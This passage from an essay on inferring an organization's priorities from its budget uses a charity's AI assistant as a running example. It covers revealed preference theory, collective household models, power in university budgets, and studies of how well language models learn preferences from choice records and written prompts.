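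No sensible person would explain a director's hiring this way, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards under consideration may avoid some of their results. A simple enough restriction makes the error much smaller. Suppose a dollar of food does all its good now, a dollar of training does all its good in ten years, and the board values the last dollar of each equally. The board must then rate the eventual good from a dollar of training at 1.67 times the good from a dollar of food if γ = 0.95, and at 2.87 times if γ = 0.90. The difference is serious, but it doesn't make the estimate meaningless. However, a restriction strong enough to prevent absurd answers may also exclude the true one.

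Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about what each action leads to, including errors about the board's beliefs about impact. By contrast, getting β wrong in the Boltzmann model doesn't change the ranking. If the director's β were 2 instead of 1, the gaps between food, training and advocacy would halve but their order would stay the same. The assistant therefore doesn't need to know how careless the director is to infer the ranking, as long as the mistakes are random in the way the model assumes.

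Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too constructed tiny biases that cause huge errors, but only by distorting behavior at exactly the points the observer happened to see. They then proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model of choice. Roughly, the condition requires that if caring more about something makes an action less attractive, caring even more never makes it attractive again. In tests with simulated biases and with real people playing a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear when the condition holds, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

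Inferring priorities is also difficult when the person is still learning, as a director in their first year would be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that an observer may not be able to recover all of a learner's preferences, even if the learner's average performance approaches the best possible. Someone who always picks their favorite never shows how they rank the other options. Boltzmann mistakes do reveal that ranking, as they did with the director's 35 afternoons, but a person could make exactly these mistakes only if they knew precisely how good every option was.

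Given these results, the charity's assistant should try several models of the board and give most weight to conclusions that hold under all of them. The 60 percent share for food reflects a current choice only if the board reconsiders its budget each year. The board's decision to give most of the bequest to training is more robust evidence. If the board chooses carefully, it wanted to expand training faster than food. If it usually follows habit, it must have had a reason to depart from its usual shares. If it looks only a year ahead, it favored training even without counting the later benefits. But all three readings assume that the board gave money to training because it valued training.

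### Commitments and social rules

People can choose something they don't want without making a mistake. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticized the assumption that choices simply reveal what people prefer. In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Peter and Schmid say that Sen's argument depends on separating narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If the director feeds a hungry family out of sympathy, doing so also makes the director happier. Someone who acts from commitment does what they think they should, even if another option would suit them better.

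Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The chooser asks which apple his friend would have taken. The friend says the small one, and the chooser asks why he is complaining, since that is the apple he got. But the friend wanted the large apple and would have taken the small one out of politeness. Peacock discusses a reading of the story in which the friend is following a social norm.

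Peacock also describes Sen's point that people can sometimes satisfy their true preferences better if they all follow a moral rule instead of acting on those preferences. Suppose five charities agree informally that each will spend a tenth of its budget on advocacy. Each would rather leave the work to the other four, but all are better off if everyone contributes. The board's 10 percent is then evidence that it keeps its word, but very weak evidence of how much it likes advocacy. An assistant that assumed the smallest budget line was the lowest priority might cut it and break the agreement. An assistant that assumed the board spent the money because it loved advocacy might continue the spending after the agreement ended, when the board would have stopped.

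*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect one ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarize their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. A ranking inferred from the charity's budget describes only the board's actual choices. If the assistant calls that ranking the board's values, it is claiming that the ranking also describes what the board thinks should be done, which requires separate evidence.

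### Whether a preference is more than a pattern

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses "preference" more broadly than Sen. As Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Hausman thinks a preference reflects everything the chooser considers relevant, which would include promises and duties. On this definition, nobody can choose against their preferences, and a board that keeps its agreement prefers, on balance, to keep it. The definition is convenient for predicting budgets, but a board may prefer to spend 10 percent on advocacy without having any enthusiasm for it. The assistant would therefore have to find out the reasons for the preference before naming the value behind it.

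Hausman also argues that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the chooser believed. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado. An observer who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the view that preferences in economics are just patterns in what people choose or would choose. In an example that Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe the options in detail, for example as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed preferences in their minds. If preferences are only patterns, economists can use them without knowing what process produced the choices, which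 is attractive when the chooser is a board.

Thoma handles cases like Sam's by describing each option as the chooser sees it, including any perceived feature that would change the choice. Sam therefore chose a spoonful of avocado, and the charity's board may be choosing "advocacy in an election year". Beck objects that the features that change a person's choices are exactly the ones their preferences respond to, so Thoma's descriptions bring back the motives they were meant to leave out. Beck adds that an observer who saw the coffee drinker only on days without important meetings could summarize those choices perfectly as "always prefers coffee" and still be wrong about the morning of a meeting.

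An assistant that followed Thoma could report that the board has given advocacy a tenth of its money in years without an election. It could not call this a value, because a preference in Thoma's sense does not include the board's reasons. The objection about the coffee drinker seems decisive for an assistant with only a short record of the board's choices, because it needs to know something about those reasons to judge whether the pattern will continue in an election year.

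### Setting aside suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel use choices as a guide without first working out the goals behind them. In their system, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the two may have no ranking. They prove that these rankings never form a loop, however inconsistent the choices are.

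Suppose a donor offers the charity a choice between a refrigerated van and a training class on three occasions. The board takes the van in March and June but the class in September, so neither ranks above the other. The assistant then finds that the board's papers for September wrongly described the van as unrefrigerated. Bernheim and Rangel would discard the September choice because the board misunderstood its options, and the van would then rank above the class.

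Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices in which people misunderstood their options because of failures of attention or memory, bad forecasts or slow learning from experience. In one of their examples, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, but we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made under better ones. By this definition, habit alone isn't enough reason to discard a budget. The board's decision to renew the 60 percent share counts if members understood the alternatives, but it is suspect if they didn't realize that they could change the share.

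A person's choices can conflict even when they understand their options. A director may decide on Monday to spend Friday afternoon writing testimony, then choose on Friday to answer messages. The director may judge better on Monday, away from temptation, or on Friday, when they know how tired they are. Asking them on Monday which decision should count doesn't settle this, because their answer is another choice made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel also see problems with following whatever the person chooses most often, since people may see their options most clearly in a rare situation.

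An assistant could give a suspect choice less weight instead of discarding it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for training AI systems on people's comparisons of the systems' outputs. The usual method uses the same β for every comparison, while the paper's method sets β according to how reliable each comparison is likely to be. If the board rates the van two points above the class, it will choose the van 88 percent of the time with β = 1, but only 55 percent of the time with β = 0.1. A low β might be appropriate for a vote at the end of a four-hour meeting, and the vote would then barely affect the estimate.

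Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, and don't claim that their ranking reveals what people really want. This lets them avoid deciding between the careful director and the contrary one. But the rule that misinformed choices shouldn't count is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, even if few people would reject it. The assistant can say that the board chose the van whenever it understood the offer, but it can't conclude from this alone that the board values food distribution more than training, because the board may have promised the van to a partner. It should also tell the director that the ranking depends on setting aside the September vote, since the director may remember another reason the board wanted the class.

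## Deciding whose priorities an organization's budget shows

So far we have treated the charity's board as a single chooser. Real boards have several members, and a budget they all accept may not match what any of them wants. Suppose two members, Ruth and Omar, set the budget together with equal power. Ruth thinks food should get 90 percent of the money, Omar thinks it should get 30 percent, and they agree on 60. An assistant that reports 60 percent as the board's ideal describes a view that neither of them holds.

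If Ruth retires and nobody replaces her, Omar can have his 30 percent. Food then loses $300,000 a year even though nobody has changed their mind.

We can write their compromise as a weighted average, where μ is Ruth's share of the power:

food's share = μ × 90% + (1 − μ) × 30%

With equal power, μ is 0.5 and food gets 60 percent. If Ruth becomes chair and μ rises to two-thirds, food gets 70 percent. If both members have Cobb–Douglas priorities, this average also maximizes the power-weighted sum of their utilities, so any other split would be worse for at least one of them.

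While μ stays the same, such a board responds to prices exactly as one person who wanted 60 percent would, and it passes GARP every year, so the assistant can't detect the disagreement from the spending. Two members who wanted to spend 80 and 20 percent on food would also produce this budget if the one who wanted 80 percent had two-thirds of the power.

A cut can shift the balance between them. If the whole $50,000 comes from food, food's share of the smaller budget falls to 57.9 percent, as if Ruth's share of the power had dropped from 50 to 46 percent. If none of it comes from food, food's share rises to 63.2 percent, as if hers had risen to 55 percent.

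Voting can even create a loop when every voter is consistent. Suppose three members rank the van, the class and the poster campaign like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Van | Class | Campaign |
| Omar | Class | Campaign | Van |
| Lena | Campaign | Van | Class |

Two of the three board members prefer the van to the class, two prefer the class to the campaign, and two prefer the campaign to the van. The board's votes therefore form the loop that Houthakker's condition rules out, although each member has a stable ranking.

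### The collective model of the household

The best-developed theory of how groups divide money is about families. Economists used to treat a household as one person. In 1988, Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a collective model, in which each member has their own preferences and the household reaches an efficient outcome. Efficient here means that no other affordable choice would make one member better off without making another worse off. The household then acts as if it maximized

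μ₁U₁ + μ₂U₂ + …

within its budget, where each U is one member's utility and each μ is that member's power. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (2025) describes efficiency as a minimal condition for rational choice in a group and treats the bargaining itself as a black box.

The weights can change with prices, income and what economists call distribution factors. Distribution factors, such as divorce law, affect the outcome only by changing the members' power. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, cite a study of South African pensions in which the effect on children's health depended considerably on whether a man or a woman received the money. The recipient's sex should not have mattered in a household with a single set of goals. At the charity, a new rule that gives the chair a casting vote would be a distribution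 factor, because it gives the chair more power without changing what a meal costs or what anyone wants.

Chiappori and Ekeland find that an observer generally can't work out the members' preferences and power from a group's total purchases, even knowing exactly how those purchases would respond to every price, because infinitely many combinations of preferences and power would produce the same purchases. But the observer can usually recover both if each member has at least one good that only they use and the members share all the other goods.

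If the goods are private, the members in effect divide their income and then each spend their own part. The observer can't fully recover that division, but can still tell whether a change in prices or income would help or harm each member. *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2009), the published version, requires only that each member goes without at least one good, which is a weaker condition in groups of three or more.

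Board members care about the charity's programs but don't use them themselves, so the programs are more like shared goods. A program that only one member cares about is the equivalent of an exclusive good. Suppose only Ruth cares about a shelter kitchen and only Omar cares about a welding course. The value of the last dollar spent on the kitchen then depends on Ruth's priorities and power but not on Omar's priorities. An assistant could learn from the minutes who cares about which program, but it could learn very little from six annual budgets about how spending responds to prices.

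Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior*, adapted the model to short records. They search for a way to divide the group's purchases among its members so that each member's part satisfies GARP. When a good is shared, they divide its price instead, according to what the good is worth to each member. The search also gives upper and lower limits on each member's share of the group's income. Knowing who used some of the goods usually narrows these limits, though they can be narrow without that information.

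This approach can explain the board's earlier two-year loop, in which it bought 20 pallets and 40 training places, then 40 pallets and 20 training places after prices swapped. Food received $20,000 in year one and $80,000 in year two. If Ruth cares only about food and Omar only about training, both members were consistent, and Ruth's share of the money rose from 20 to 80 percent.

This explanation can fit any budget if the board has at least as many members as budget lines, because we can always suppose that each line has a member who cares about nothing else. The charity has three lines, so no budget could fail the test if the board had three or more members. The assistant would need to know something about the members' actual views before it could test whether they had bargained efficiently.

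Efficiency is also a questionable assumption. *Intra-Household Management of Joint Resources* (2021) cites Christopher Udry's finding that farming households in Burkina Faso did not divide their resources efficiently, and says later research supports it. The charity would be similarly inefficient if the food and training managers each kept a half-used van because they refused to share. Power can change too. *Identification of Time-Varying Transformation Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) cites evidence from Japanese households that the weights shift over time, so an assistant shouldn't assume that last year's balance of power still holds.

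### Whether people want the same things in a group

Researchers often infer what they can't observe inside a household by assuming that people in couples have the same preferences as single people. Hubner (2026) tested this assumption in *It's complicated*, using data on childless couples and single people in the Netherlands, Russia and Spain.

The test checks whether a couple's purchases over three periods could be an efficient compromise if each partner had the preferences of some single person in the data. Many pairs of singles may fit a given couple. If preferences are stable, some mix of these matches should reproduce how often each pattern of purchases occurs among couples, single men and single women.

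In the Dutch data on 605 couples and 463 singles, no mix came close enough, and the test clearly rejected stable preferences. The evidence elsewhere is weaker than Hubner's overall conclusion suggests. The test rejected stable preferences at the usual 5 percent level in only two of the ten sets of Russian years. The Spanish samples had between 4 and 15 singles each, and Hubner acknowledges that these small numbers may explain the rejections there. Results for goods that couples share, such as housing, were mixed.

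Hubner did not observe anyone both before and after they formed a couple, so the Dutch result could mean that living together changes what people want, or that people who form couples already differ from those who stay single. Either way, an assistant shouldn't assume it can infer the position Omar takes on the board from how he runs his own small foundation.

The Dutch data also show how much easier it is for a group to look rational. Only 7 of the 605 couples failed the collective test, while 83 of the 463 singles failed ordinary GARP.

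### Power in a university budget

Budgets in larger organizations can also depend on power. Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) studied how the University of Illinois divided its general funds, the money that administrators could allocate most freely. *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985) describes the study, which covered 29 departments over 13 years. Each department head rated every department's power on an eight-point scale, and the researchers also counted each department's seats on important committees. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

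More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after Pfeffer and Salancik controlled for teaching load, national rank and number of faculty. Budgets also followed teaching load, but less closely in more powerful departments. An assistant could look for the same pattern at the charity. If training money rises and falls with the waiting list while food money stays the same regardless of demand, the food manager may have unusual influence.

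In a companion study that Bell also describes, the heads' ratings of a department's power correlated at 0.72 with its share of outside grants and contracts. The university may therefore have been rewarding departments for bringing in money it needed. The heads may also have rated a department as powerful partly because they could see that it was well funded.

The companion study suggests that power matters most for scarce resources. After allowing for objective criteria, seats on the university's research board correlated at 0.83 with graduate fellowships, which heads considered scarcest, and at −0.21 with summer faculty fellowships, which were easier to get. But the research board made some of these allocations itself. When the researchers used the heads' ratings instead, the correlation for graduate fellowships was only 0.25.

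Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found a similar pattern at the University of Minnesota when they compared years of plentiful state funding with the lean years of 1971 to 1974. According to Bell, having an outside advisory board was about three times as strongly associated with extra money in the lean years as in the plentiful ones, while workload mattered only in the plentiful years. Committee seats did not help departments in either period.

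An assistant that uses a past lean year to learn how the board handles cuts should therefore be careful, because those cuts may reflect who had the most influence rather than what the board valued most.

Bell reports a later study of 38 departments at Stanford, where power affected budgets less than it did at Illinois. Stanford's provost's office judged requests against explicit criteria, but Bell adds that the provost had used power to get those criteria accepted. A written formula can therefore result from an earlier bargain, and an assistant that finds one should ask who chose it.

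### Money inside firms

Economists say a firm has an internal capital market when its headquarters collects money from several divisions and decides where to reinvest it. We have already discussed two explanations for why firms subsidize weak divisions: conflicts with division managers and a habit of splitting money evenly.

Under the conflict explanation, a manager whose division has few good projects may have more time to lobby, or headquarters may pay to keep a manager who could otherwise leave or cause trouble. In either case, extra money for the weak division would not show that headquarters thought the division was promising.

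An assistant could distinguish the two explanations by looking at what changes the split. If the firm merges two headings and the combined division gets less than the two did separately, an even split across headings is the more likely explanation. If the headings stay the same but a division's budget falls when its manager retires, the manager's influence is more likely. The new manager may also have worse projects, so the assistant should compare the division's prospects before and after the change.

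### Vacancies and job grades

A staffing plan records the posts an organization has agreed to, which may differ from the people it employs. Suppose the charity's training program has four instructor posts at $60,000 each, but one has been empty for ten months. The plan shows $240,000 for instructors, while the payroll shows $190,000. The director wants to cut exactly the $50,000 that went unspent, so an assistant might suggest abolishing the post.

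Whether that would go against the board's priorities depends on why the post is empty. Qualified instructors may be scarce. If the charity has advertised three times and raised its offer to $70,000, it probably still wants the fourth class. If nobody has advertised the post, the board may have lost interest.

The training manager may also be keeping the vacant post to bargain with, even if the team doesn't need another instructor. Next year's negotiations will probably start from this year's number of posts, so a manager who gives one up may never get it back. A manager who keeps it could perhaps trade it later for a new classroom. The assistant should ask whether the manager would accept the same money for a different purpose. If the manager would, that suggests they care more about the size of the training budget than about having a fourth instructor.

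Job grades are also an uncertain guide to an organization's priorities. Many organizations use a formal evaluation to decide how senior a job is and what it should pay. *Rational and Coalition Models of Job Evaluation* examined six years of these evaluations at a university and concluded that a department's power can affect the results. *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* found that the effect also depended on the power of the position. If the charity grades its food coordinator above its campaigner, the difference may only reflect that the food manager argued harder.

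An assistant shouldn't assume that managers fight over every staffing decision, though. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget* followed the managers who shaped the size and makeup of one data processing department and found less bargaining than its authors had expected.

### Padded requests and showcase projects

Some figures in a budget are meant to influence the people who read it. Suppose the food manager needs $540,000 but asks for $600,000, expecting the board to trim every request by a tenth. If the board approves the full amount, the budget contains $60,000 that even the food manager didn't think necessary.

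Managers can come to pad their requests by an amount everyone expects, much as the federal agencies in the earlier study of budgeting asked for steady percentages above what they had received. Someone who knows the usual discount can still learn from these requests. But if the training manager asks for exactly what the program needs, a uniform 10 percent cut would leave training short while food, with its padded request, stayed fully funded. The assistant should compare each manager's past requests with what they received and spent. A program that spends slowly until November and then buys a year's supply of shelving probably asked for too much.

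Showcase projects are aimed at donors. Suppose the charity spends $40,000 a year on a brightly painted mobile kitchen that serves 2,000 meals, or $20 a meal, while its warehouse provides meals for $3 each. If photographs of the kitchen bring in $50,000 in donations that the charity would not otherwise receive, the kitchen more than pays for itself, and the board could sensibly keep it without caring about it at all. The spending is then better evidence of what donors like than of what the board values, so we shouldn't infer from the difference in cost that the board values a kitchen meal nearly seven times as much as a warehouse meal.

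The assistant can ask whether the board would keep the kitchen if no donor ever heard about it. It can also look at what the charity pays for that the public doesn't see. A board that buys a new van for a launch event but never budgets for repairs probably cares more about the event than about deliveries.

### What finance officials say about public budgets

Government budgets reflect the same mixture of influences on a larger scale. *What makes finance ministry officials tick* (Löffler, Sissa Velandia and Lacroix, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 142 finance ministry officials in 32 low- and middle-income countries. Asked who would most influence how the next budget divided money among sectors, the officials ranked sector ministers slightly above their own finance minister. Officials in the African countries surveyed ranked the president or prime minister first.

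When asked to name up to two main priorities for their ministry, 53 percent of the officials chose putting money where it does most good, 41 percent chose raising revenue and 31 percent chose spending more on priority policies. When asked what the ministry's leaders mainly wanted from the budget, 38 percent said fiscal discipline, the most common answer. But when asked for their own preference in a hypothetical case, 61 percent chose new health posts in underserved areas over better equipment for existing hospitals. An official may therefore help write a budget that follows the leaders' goals while personally preferring something else.

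The officials said that groups outside government also influence the budget. When asked to name up to two outside groups with the most influence, 57 percent named civil society organizations and 41 percent named aid donors and other development partners. The figure for civil society may be too high, because the survey reached officials through partner organizations that included groups promoting open government. Löffler and colleagues acknowledge that countries with stronger civil society may be overrepresented. They had 59 respondents from Uganda and only one or two from some other countries, but they weighted the answers so that no country dominated.

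The survey measured officials' opinions, not how money was spent, so it doesn't show how much of any budget each group determined. Still, its results make it hard to read a national budget as the finance minister's list of priorities.

### Telling a mandate, a leader's wishes and a bargain apart

The charity's 60 percent for food could come from its mandate (what its charter, the law or a vote of its members requires), from what a dominant leader wants, or from a bargain like Ruth and Omar's. These explanations lead to different predictions.

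| Evidence | Mandate | Leader's wishes | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader leaves | The split stays about the same | The split moves toward the successor's view | The split moves if the leader was one of the bargainers |
| A rival gains a committee seat or a casting vote | Little changes | Little changes while the leader can still overrule the rival | The rival's program gains money |
| Minutes and memos | Members cite the charter or a vote | Members defer to one person | Members trade concessions or link one line to another |

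No single row is conclusive, because a split that persists after a change of leader may reflect habit rather than a mandate, and a new leader may arrive just as local needs change. The assistant should look for events that changed someone's power but not the programs' costs or results. If Ruth missed one budget meeting because she was ill, and food's share fell to 45 percent that year and recovered the next, a bargain is the most likely explanation.

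The explanations can also apply to different parts of the same budget. The charter might require the charity to spend at least 40 percent on food, leaving Ruth and Omar to bargain over the rest. The assistant may need only a rule that fits the pattern, like McFadden's "as if" rule for freeway routes, to predict next year's budget, but it needs to identify which parts the board is free to change before it can advise on the budget.

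### Whose priorities to serve

The charity is the principal, so the assistant should serve the priorities the charity has adopted through its rules. The charter and the law come first, because neither the director nor a single board member can set them aside. Within those limits, the board's approved budget counts even if no member likes it, because the members agreed to be bound by it. The director's own wishes count in matters the board has left to the director.

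One objection is that a bargain reflects the power of those who made it, and they may not deserve that power. The families who collect food parcels, for example, have no seat on the board. That is a good reason for the assistant to mention how a cut would affect them, but not for it to quietly rewrite the agreement to fit its own idea of fairness. If it did, the charity would have a budget that nobody with the authority to approve it had chosen.

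The assistant should first find out whether the director is allowed to decide where the $50,000 cut falls. If the decision belongs to the board, the assistant can still draft whatever the director prefers, but it should label the draft as the director's proposal, not the board's priorities. A draft that keeps food at 60 percent would preserve the split that Ruth and Omar agreed on. If the draft changes that split, the assistant should say so, because one of them may see the change as breaking the agreement.

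If Ruth retires partway through the year, the approved budget stands until someone with authority changes it. For the following year, the assistant should find out who now decides and whether the charity made Ruth any promises that outlast her membership. It should not assume that 60 percent still applies, or switch to 30 percent because it has worked out what Omar wants.

If the assistant worked for Omar personally, he would be the principal, and the assistant could help him make the best honest case for 30 percent. But it should still describe 30 percent as Omar's position and 60 percent as what the board agreed to.

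## Combining the record with what the principal says

The charity's director can often settle in a sentence what six years of accounts leave unclear, such as whether the board still wants 60 percent to go to food. But people also describe their own priorities badly. An assistant that can consult both the accounts and the director has to decide how much to rely on each, what to do when they disagree, and which questions are worth the director's time.

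### Past choices against written prompts

Ellis and Huang compared the two kinds of evidence. In early 2026, they asked American adults to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The participants then chose between 13 more pairs, similar to the first. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy only the prompt, and had each predict the later choices. Participants' bonuses could depend on what either copy chose, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously. The results cover 267 people.

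| What the agent knew about the person | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Predictions from the record were only three percentage points more accurate than predictions from the prompt, and the agent could predict 65 percent of choices from general knowledge of how people treat risk. A standard economic model, which summarized each person's first 13 choices mainly by a single number for dislike of risk, predicted 75 percent. The AI agent therefore used the record about as well as the model did.

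Two hard choices were enough to match the prompt. In an easy pair, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, so most people chose the same one and their choices revealed little about them. A close decision by the charity's board, such as whether to renew the warehouse lease, may similarly reveal more than several obvious ones.

People's prompts did worse mainly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, while the prompts Claude wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546 and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. This suggests the charity's assistant could draft a statement of the board's priorities from the record and ask the director to correct it. But the quality of the draft matters. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than people's own.

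Individual results varied widely around the averages. The record predicted better for 46 percent of people and the prompt for 28 percent, with the rest tied. The record's advantage was larger for people whose choices broke the standard theory of risk more often. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so under the theory the preference should not change. Such people's preferences may be more complicated to put into words.

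People could not tell which source served them better. Ellis and Huang asked each person to pick one of the two agents to choose for them. Among people for whom one agent did better, 56 percent picked it, which is not reliably different from chance. The charity's assistant therefore shouldn't decide between the budget and the director's own description by asking the director which to use.

These percentages don't carry over to budgets. Participants chose between two visible options with known chances and prizes, and nobody else had a say. No grant, lease or old spreadsheet influenced their choices. The later lotteries also closely resembled the earlier ones, whereas the director wants a cut that the board has never had to make. A ledger is therefore probably a worse guide than 13 such choices, but the director's statement may be more informative than a lottery prompt, because the director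 knows about promises and restrictions that the ledger omits.

### How well language models learn from a record

Results are mixed on a task closer to budgeting. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) simulated investors who divided a fixed budget between two assets at changing prices. Only one asset would pay, and each was equally likely to be the one that did. In a 2026 version of the study, language models saw up to 125 of an investor's past choices and recommended how to split the budget at 25 new sets of prices.

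With five past choices, GPT-5's recommendations for a typical investor were within 5 percent of the best split on average. Adding another 120 choices did not improve them. GPT-5 learned fairly well how much investors disliked risk in general, but mostly failed to learn how much extra weight they gave to the worse outcome. When investors gave the worse outcome more weight, GPT-5 tended to recommend splits close to half and half, even after seeing a long record. Claude learned both traits for most types of investor.

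Three simple statistical methods also kept improving as the record grew, so the information GPT-5 missed was in the data. Kim and colleagues recommend checking a language model against methods like these. The charity's assistant could fit the constant-elasticity formula by computer and compare the result with its own reading of the budget. If the two differ widely, it should ask the director before relying on either.

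Models can also guess preferences without any record. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (Damle and Faltings, 2025) tested three open models from 2024 on 24 cases of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. The models chose projects after seeing the votes, a description of the votes in words, or only the voters' age, sex and education. The paper scored their choices by how many votes the projects had received, relative to a simple algorithm that picks the projects with the most votes per dollar. The models averaged 67 percent of the algorithm's score with the votes, 70 percent with the descriptions and 68 percent with only the voters' details.

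Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer what a community wants. But it may also show that the models used the votes badly, since losing them made no difference on average. In one case, a model stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. About a quarter of all allocations broke the budget or the required format. The best combination of model and instructions did benefit from the votes, scoring 90 percent with them and 82 percent without.

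Newer models can predict a good deal about what people in general want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked 2,907 Americans and GPT-5.4 to choose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, lifespan, hardship at work and other respects. They estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people would prefer in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. They say they cannot establish whether a model can reveal a particular person's preferences.

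For the charity, such knowledge provides a first guess, like the 65 percent that Ellis and Huang's agent managed without any information. An assistant that relied on that guess would give the director a budget suited to a typical food charity, which might protect food and cut advocacy. But this charity may be the only organization in town that campaigns on hunger.

### When the record and the statement disagree

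In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agent given the record of choices and the agent given the prompt disagreed on 25 percent of the later decisions. Each decision had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. In every 100 decisions, they agreed on 75 and were right on 60 of those. Of the other 25, the agent with the record was right on about 14 and the agent with the prompt on 11. Overall, the agent with the record was right about 74 percent of the time and the agent with the prompt 71 percent.

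When the two sources agreed, the prediction was right 80 percent of the time, and when they disagreed, choosing between them was close to a coin flip. If the two agents had made their mistakes independently, they would have been right 87 percent of the time when they agreed. But both agents used the same general knowledge and found the same pairs easy or hard. Similarly, if a director at the charity rereads last year's budget just before describing the board's priorities, the description is not fully independent of the budget.

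Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the record and the prompt. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from the companies' training methods, since Anthropic's puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, but they did not test this. Favoring the prompt would have slightly reduced Claude's accuracy unless Claude could tell when the prompt was right. Given the same ledger and the same message from a charity's director, the two models could produce different budgets.

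An assistant should also follow a statement when it is an instruction from someone with the authority to decide. If a director with that authority says "take the cut from food", the assistant should do so even if the record suggests that the board would have cut training. It can mention the difference once, in case the director has overlooked something. If the director instead says "food is our top priority", that is a description, which the assistant should weigh against the record.

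Recent instructions also count for more than old habits. In some *iPrefBench* tasks, a user who usually takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip. Agents chose wrongly for the user more often when a request contradicted past behavior in this way than across the benchmark as a whole.

Some conflicts between the record and what the principal says are only apparent. A director who says advocacy matters most, although it gets 10 percent of the budget, may have another of the three meanings of "priority" in mind. The director may also be describing a change that the next budget will show, or a personal view that the board doesn't share.

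If the record and the principal's statement still really conflict, which one to trust depends on why they conflict. Abdel Haq and colleagues describe people who believe that life is priceless but fail to wear a seatbelt. Their stated belief is better evidence of what they want, because inattention or weak self-control explains the behavior. The same paper mentions people who say relationships matter more than income but choose the higher-paying job. Which source is right is harder to tell in this case, since the statement may be what people think they ought to say, or the job may pay for something their family needs. The assistant can't work out the reason from the size of the gap, so it will often have to ask.

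### Questions that separate the explanations

It is better to ask the director about a specific budget change for which the competing explanations predict different answers than to ask "What are your priorities?" The general question will probably get the same kind of short, general answer that made the lottery prompts uninformative. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that language models tend to ask generic, safe questions like this unless something rewards them for reducing uncertainty.

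Four different boards could have written the charity's current budget:

- The fixed-share board wants 60 percent for food, 30 for training and 10 for advocacy, whatever the total.
- The protective board first sets aside $400,000 for food and $100,000 for advocacy. It then gives 40 percent of the rest to food and 60 percent to training.
- The outdated board would now prefer 50, 40 and 10 percent, but hasn't reconsidered the budget.
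- The restricted board has a grant that ties all $600,000 to food. It would prefer 40, 45 and 15 percent.

If each board has Cobb–Douglas priorities over the money it is free to divide, we can work out its answers to three questions. How would it divide an unrestricted gift of $50,000? If it had to cut $100,000 (10 percent of the budget), what would it cut? And would it like to move $10,000 from food to training?

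| Board | Extra $50,000 | Cut of $100,000 | Move $10,000 to training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-share | $30,000 food, $15,000 training, $5,000 advocacy | $60,000 food, $30,000 training, $10,000 advocacy | No |
| Protective | $20,000 food, $30,000 training | $40,000 food, $60,000 training | No |
| Outdated | All to training | All from food | Yes |
| Restricted | $37,500 training, $12,500 advocacy | $75,000 training, $25,000 advocacy | Yes, if the funder allowed it |

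The question about extra money shows where the next dollar would do the most good by the board's standards. The outdated and restricted boards may answer it the same way, since both would put most of the money into training. Their answers to a forced cut would differ, because the outdated board would take the whole cut from food, while the restricted board gains nothing by cutting food. The cut also shows which programs have a minimum. For example, the protective board would leave advocacy alone, although it spends no more on it than the others do.

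The swap tests whether the board still wants the current split. If the director would eagerly move $10,000 to training, something other than the board's current priorities is keeping the money in food.

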